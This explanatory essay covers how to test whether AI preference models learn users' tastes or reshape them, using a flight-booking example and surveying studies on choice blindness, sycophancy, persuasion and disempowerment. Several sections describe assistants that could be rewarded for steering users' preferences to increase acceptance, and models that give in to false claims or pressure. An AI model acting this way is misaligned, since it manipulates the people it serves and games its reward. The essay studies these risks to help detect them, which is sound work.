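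Wu repeated the experiment with the kind of feedback that companies use to train chatbots. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. For four of the pairs, the page that asked for their reasons showed the response they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected. They reported 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 people reported none. One person had chosen an explanation of how the planet Venus became associated with Lucifer. After the swap, that person praised the other response as "specific and accurate", although it called Lucifer a planet.

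People didn't report 91% of the swaps, but that figure may overstate how often they were fooled. Language models classified the written reasons, and counted a swap as detected only if the person said explicitly that the response wasn't the one they had selected. Someone who noticed a swap but blamed the website and carried on was counted as not detecting it. 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, including nine who reported none at the time but described the trick afterwards. Participants also had little at stake. A traveller who had paid for a direct flight would notice a nine-hour layover on her ticket, but she might not notice that her profile said "layovers under three hours" when she had said two.

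Asking a language model to check the profile on the user's behalf may not avoid this problem, because such a digital twin's approval is weak evidence that the profile is right. Wu gave fifteen models a similar test, telling them that they had chosen the response they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake while their earlier reasoning was still in their context. But when Wu removed the reasoning and left only the choice, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false statement 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Most models also abandoned their choice when the experimenter openly disagreed with it, at a median rate of 91.4% across the thirteen that Wu tested properly.

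### When a description changes the next choice

A false description does more harm if the user starts to act on it. Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, told people that an AI system had assessed their values, but had assigned the assessments at random. Participants then decided which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. One patient would live longer with the transplant, and the other had more children to support. For comparison, some participants heard that the assessment came from a test by expert psychologists. The results for 369 people were:

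| What participants were told about themselves | Choices favouring the longer life |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% |
| They care more about life expectancy, according to AI | 45% |
| They care more about life expectancy, according to psychologists | 60% |
| They care more about dependants, according to AI | 42% |
| They care more about dependants, according to psychologists | 42% |

Only the 60% figure differed reliably from the first row. An earlier experiment with 322 people found a larger effect of the AI statement about life expectancy (56% against 45%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. This is weak evidence that an AI assessment changes choices, and people may trust such assessments more or less now than they did in 2020.

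The first experiment in the series found no effect. People had made ten choices before they heard the assessment, and Chan and colleagues suggest that they had settled on a rule by then. If so, a statement such as "You care more about comfort than price" would affect a new user more than one with years of travel habits.

Some effects of false feedback last beyond the next question. According to Wu, people whose choices between faces had been swapped later chose in line with the swap. In another study, secretly reversing people's answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote.

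### Making people easier to predict

An assistant can influence a user's answers through the information it displays, even if it makes no claim about her. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues studied this with a simple driving game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains AI systems on people's judgements.) A van lost a point for each move and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. The researchers taught everyone this scoring, so they knew what participants were supposed to value.

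Participants then compared pairs of short routes. People can judge a route by the points scored along it or by how close the driving comes to the best possible. These measures can give different results when a van collects a coin but moves away from its destination. Showing one of the measures beside each route made people's answers fit the corresponding rule more closely, although nobody told them to use it. Teaching people a rule beforehand had the same effect.

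The researchers wanted to change how people answered, not what they wanted. They expected the learning formula to recover people's goals more accurately if people answered in the way it assumes. This worked when they taught people to judge by the quality of the driving. When they taught people to judge by points, the answers fitted the formula better, but the goals learned from them led to comparatively poor driving.

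A flight assistant could have the same problem if it listed a "true cost" beside each ticket that added $25 for every hour of waiting. The user might start picking the lowest figure, and a model that valued her time at $25 an hour would predict her choices very well without having learned how much she minds waiting. In the driving game, the researchers could check the result against the scoring they had taught, but nobody has a similar record of what an hour is worth to her.

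Writing assistants can also influence opinions. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had about 1,500 people write about whether social media is good for society. Some worked with a language model that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Its suggestions affected what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a later survey. Wu cites more recent research which found that language models can be substantially persuasive on political issues.

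Choosing can change a preference. Kanwal and Tran review experiments in which people valued an option more after choosing it and valued the rejected one less, most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. If the user has no firm view on a two-hour layover and accepts the assistant's suggestion, she may like such layovers more next time. The model may then predict her next choice correctly, but the assistant may have helped create the preference.

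### Rewarding an assistant that can change its user

The influence becomes more worrying if the assistant is trained to maximise agreement. Suppose the developer rewards it each time the user accepts a suggested ticket. If it adapts its suggestions to her present taste, she accepts 70% of them. It could instead push direct flights for three trips, when she would accept only half, and thereby change her taste so that she accepts 95% from then on. Over $n$ trips, with $n$ at least 3, the expected numbers of acceptances are

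$$\text{adapting: } 0.7n, \qquad \text{pushing: } 1.5 + 0.95(n-3).$$

Pushing gives more total acceptances than adapting from the sixth trip onwards. Over 20 trips, it gives about 17.7, compared with 14 for adapting. The developer needn't intend this, because training that rewards acceptance will favour pushing if the assistant discovers it.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Micah Carroll and colleagues show that methods that treat preferences as fixed can reward a system for changing them in ways the person may not want. One partial remedy is to reward the system over a shorter period. In the example, an assistant rewarded only for the next five trips gains nothing by pushing. But it also has little reason to help her keep to a yearly travel budget, and it may still find ways to influence a single booking.

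Another option is to judge every suggestion by the preferences she had at the start. The assistant would then gain nothing from giving her a taste for direct flights, but it would also have to ignore changes it didn't cause, such as her wanting shorter journeys after having a child. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining what the system should aim for and find that each either allows unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious.

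### Approval now and regret later

An assistant can help a user by changing her choice, as when it tells her about a $90 bag fee and she switches tickets. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to distinguish harmful influence. It defines an AI system as disempowering someone in a given situation to the extent that it makes the person's beliefs less accurate, or leads to value judgements or actions that don't reflect the person's own values. An assistant would do this if it exaggerated the risk of missed connections to sell her a direct flight.

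Applying the definition requires knowing the person's values, which are often unclear from a conversation. The researchers, some of whom work at Anthropic, therefore mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Of these, 0.076% showed severe potential for distorting someone's beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%).

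The researchers also found that, among conversations users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. Yet some people who sent messages that Claude had written for them later expressed regret, saying things such as "it wasn't me". Signs that someone had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018% of the 1.5 million conversations, or about 270. The true number is probably higher, because people who regret following advice may never go back and say so.

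The study didn't follow individuals from a rating to its consequences, so these results don't show that the same people approved first and regretted it later. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that the high ratings may reflect a real wish to let someone else decide. Still, a developer shouldn't treat a thumbs-up as evidence that the user will be glad of the advice next month. Training on ratings can make the problem worse. It made the fine-tuned models that Kirk and colleagues tested more sycophantic.

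### Hiding predictions and adding decoys

The tester can record the assistant's prediction and hide it until the user has answered, as in the test of reflective choices, so that she doesn't just accept it. The tester also has to remove indirect hints. If the assistant normally lists its top-ranked ticket first, the usual order reveals the prediction, so the tester should randomize the order.

Sealing predictions makes the assistant less useful during the test, because the user gets an unsorted list and no recommendation. The tester could limit this to one trip in ten, but a user who flies 20 times a year would then provide only two held-out choices a year. Choices from hypothetical lists would be quicker to collect but would bring back hypothetical bias. If a year of recommendations has already changed the user's preferences, sealing the next prediction won't reveal what they were before.

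Decoys measure how readily she agrees. On some hypothetical lists, the tester shows her a ticket picked at random and presents it in the same way as a real prediction. With three tickets, the decoy is the one she would have picked a third of the time, so her rate of accepting decoys is

$$d = \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3}\,c.$$

If she accepts 60% of the decoys, $c$ is 0.4. Suppose she also accepts 82% of the model's real predictions. Solving the first formula for $a$ then gives

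$$a = \frac{0.82 - 0.4}{1 - 0.4} = 0.7,$$

so the model would have matched about 70% of her unprompted choices. This is probably an overestimate, since the model's mistakes are likely to be more plausible than random tickets, and she would accept them more readily.

The tester can use decoys for written profiles too, by mixing the user's profile with a generic one and some that describe other travellers. If the user approves of her own profile 80% of the time and the generic one 75% of the time, her approval mostly reflects the Forer effect. The tester first has to remove details that identify her, because she would recognise her profile from a mention of her sister in Lisbon even if all the preferences in it were wrong.

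The main drawbacks of decoys are that they deceive the user and that a false profile might influence her later choices. The tester can reduce both problems by telling her beforehand that some items aren't about her and by showing the profiles only after she has made all the held-out choices. But a user who expects decoys will read more critically than she would in daily use, so the test may underestimate how easily she normally agrees with a profile.

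### Comparing users with and without the assistant

To measure the effect of long use, the tester needs people who don't use the assistant. For example, a developer could build preference models for 1,000 new users and then give the assistant to half of them, chosen at random. After six months, everyone chooses from new lists without seeing any predictions. The developer tests the original models, which have received no new data. The results might look like this:

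| Group | Match rate at the start | Match rate after six months |
|---|---|---|
| With the assistant | 70% | 84% |
| Without it | 70% | 68% |

The models haven't changed, so the higher match rate in the first row can't come from learning more about the users. The 16-point gap after six months is an estimate of how much using the assistant made people's choices fit its original predictions. Some of that change may be welcome, for instance if people tried short layovers on its advice and found that they didn't mind them. To find out, the developer would have to check what the users had learned and whether it was true.

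This comparison is expensive, and it requires half of the volunteers to go without the product for six months. Some of them will use another company's assistant instead, which would make the gap harder to interpret. The result is also an average, so it doesn't show which users changed. A single user could alternate between months with and without the assistant, but a taste she acquired in one month could carry over into the next.

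Delayed questions are easier to arrange. A month after a trip, the assistant can ask the user which ticket she would choose now, without reminding her what it recommended. By then she has experienced the layover and may have forgotten the assistant's argument for the ticket. But she may also judge the ticket by bad luck, such as a cancelled connection, or have grown fond of it because she chose it. Unhappy users may have stopped using the assistant and never see the question.

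It helps to ask about new tickets as well as the old one, preferably after she has booked a few trips without the assistant. If she goes back to choosing short layovers, her taste for direct flights probably depended on the assistant's recommendations. If she still flies direct, she may have discovered that she likes it or got used to what the assistant kept offering her.
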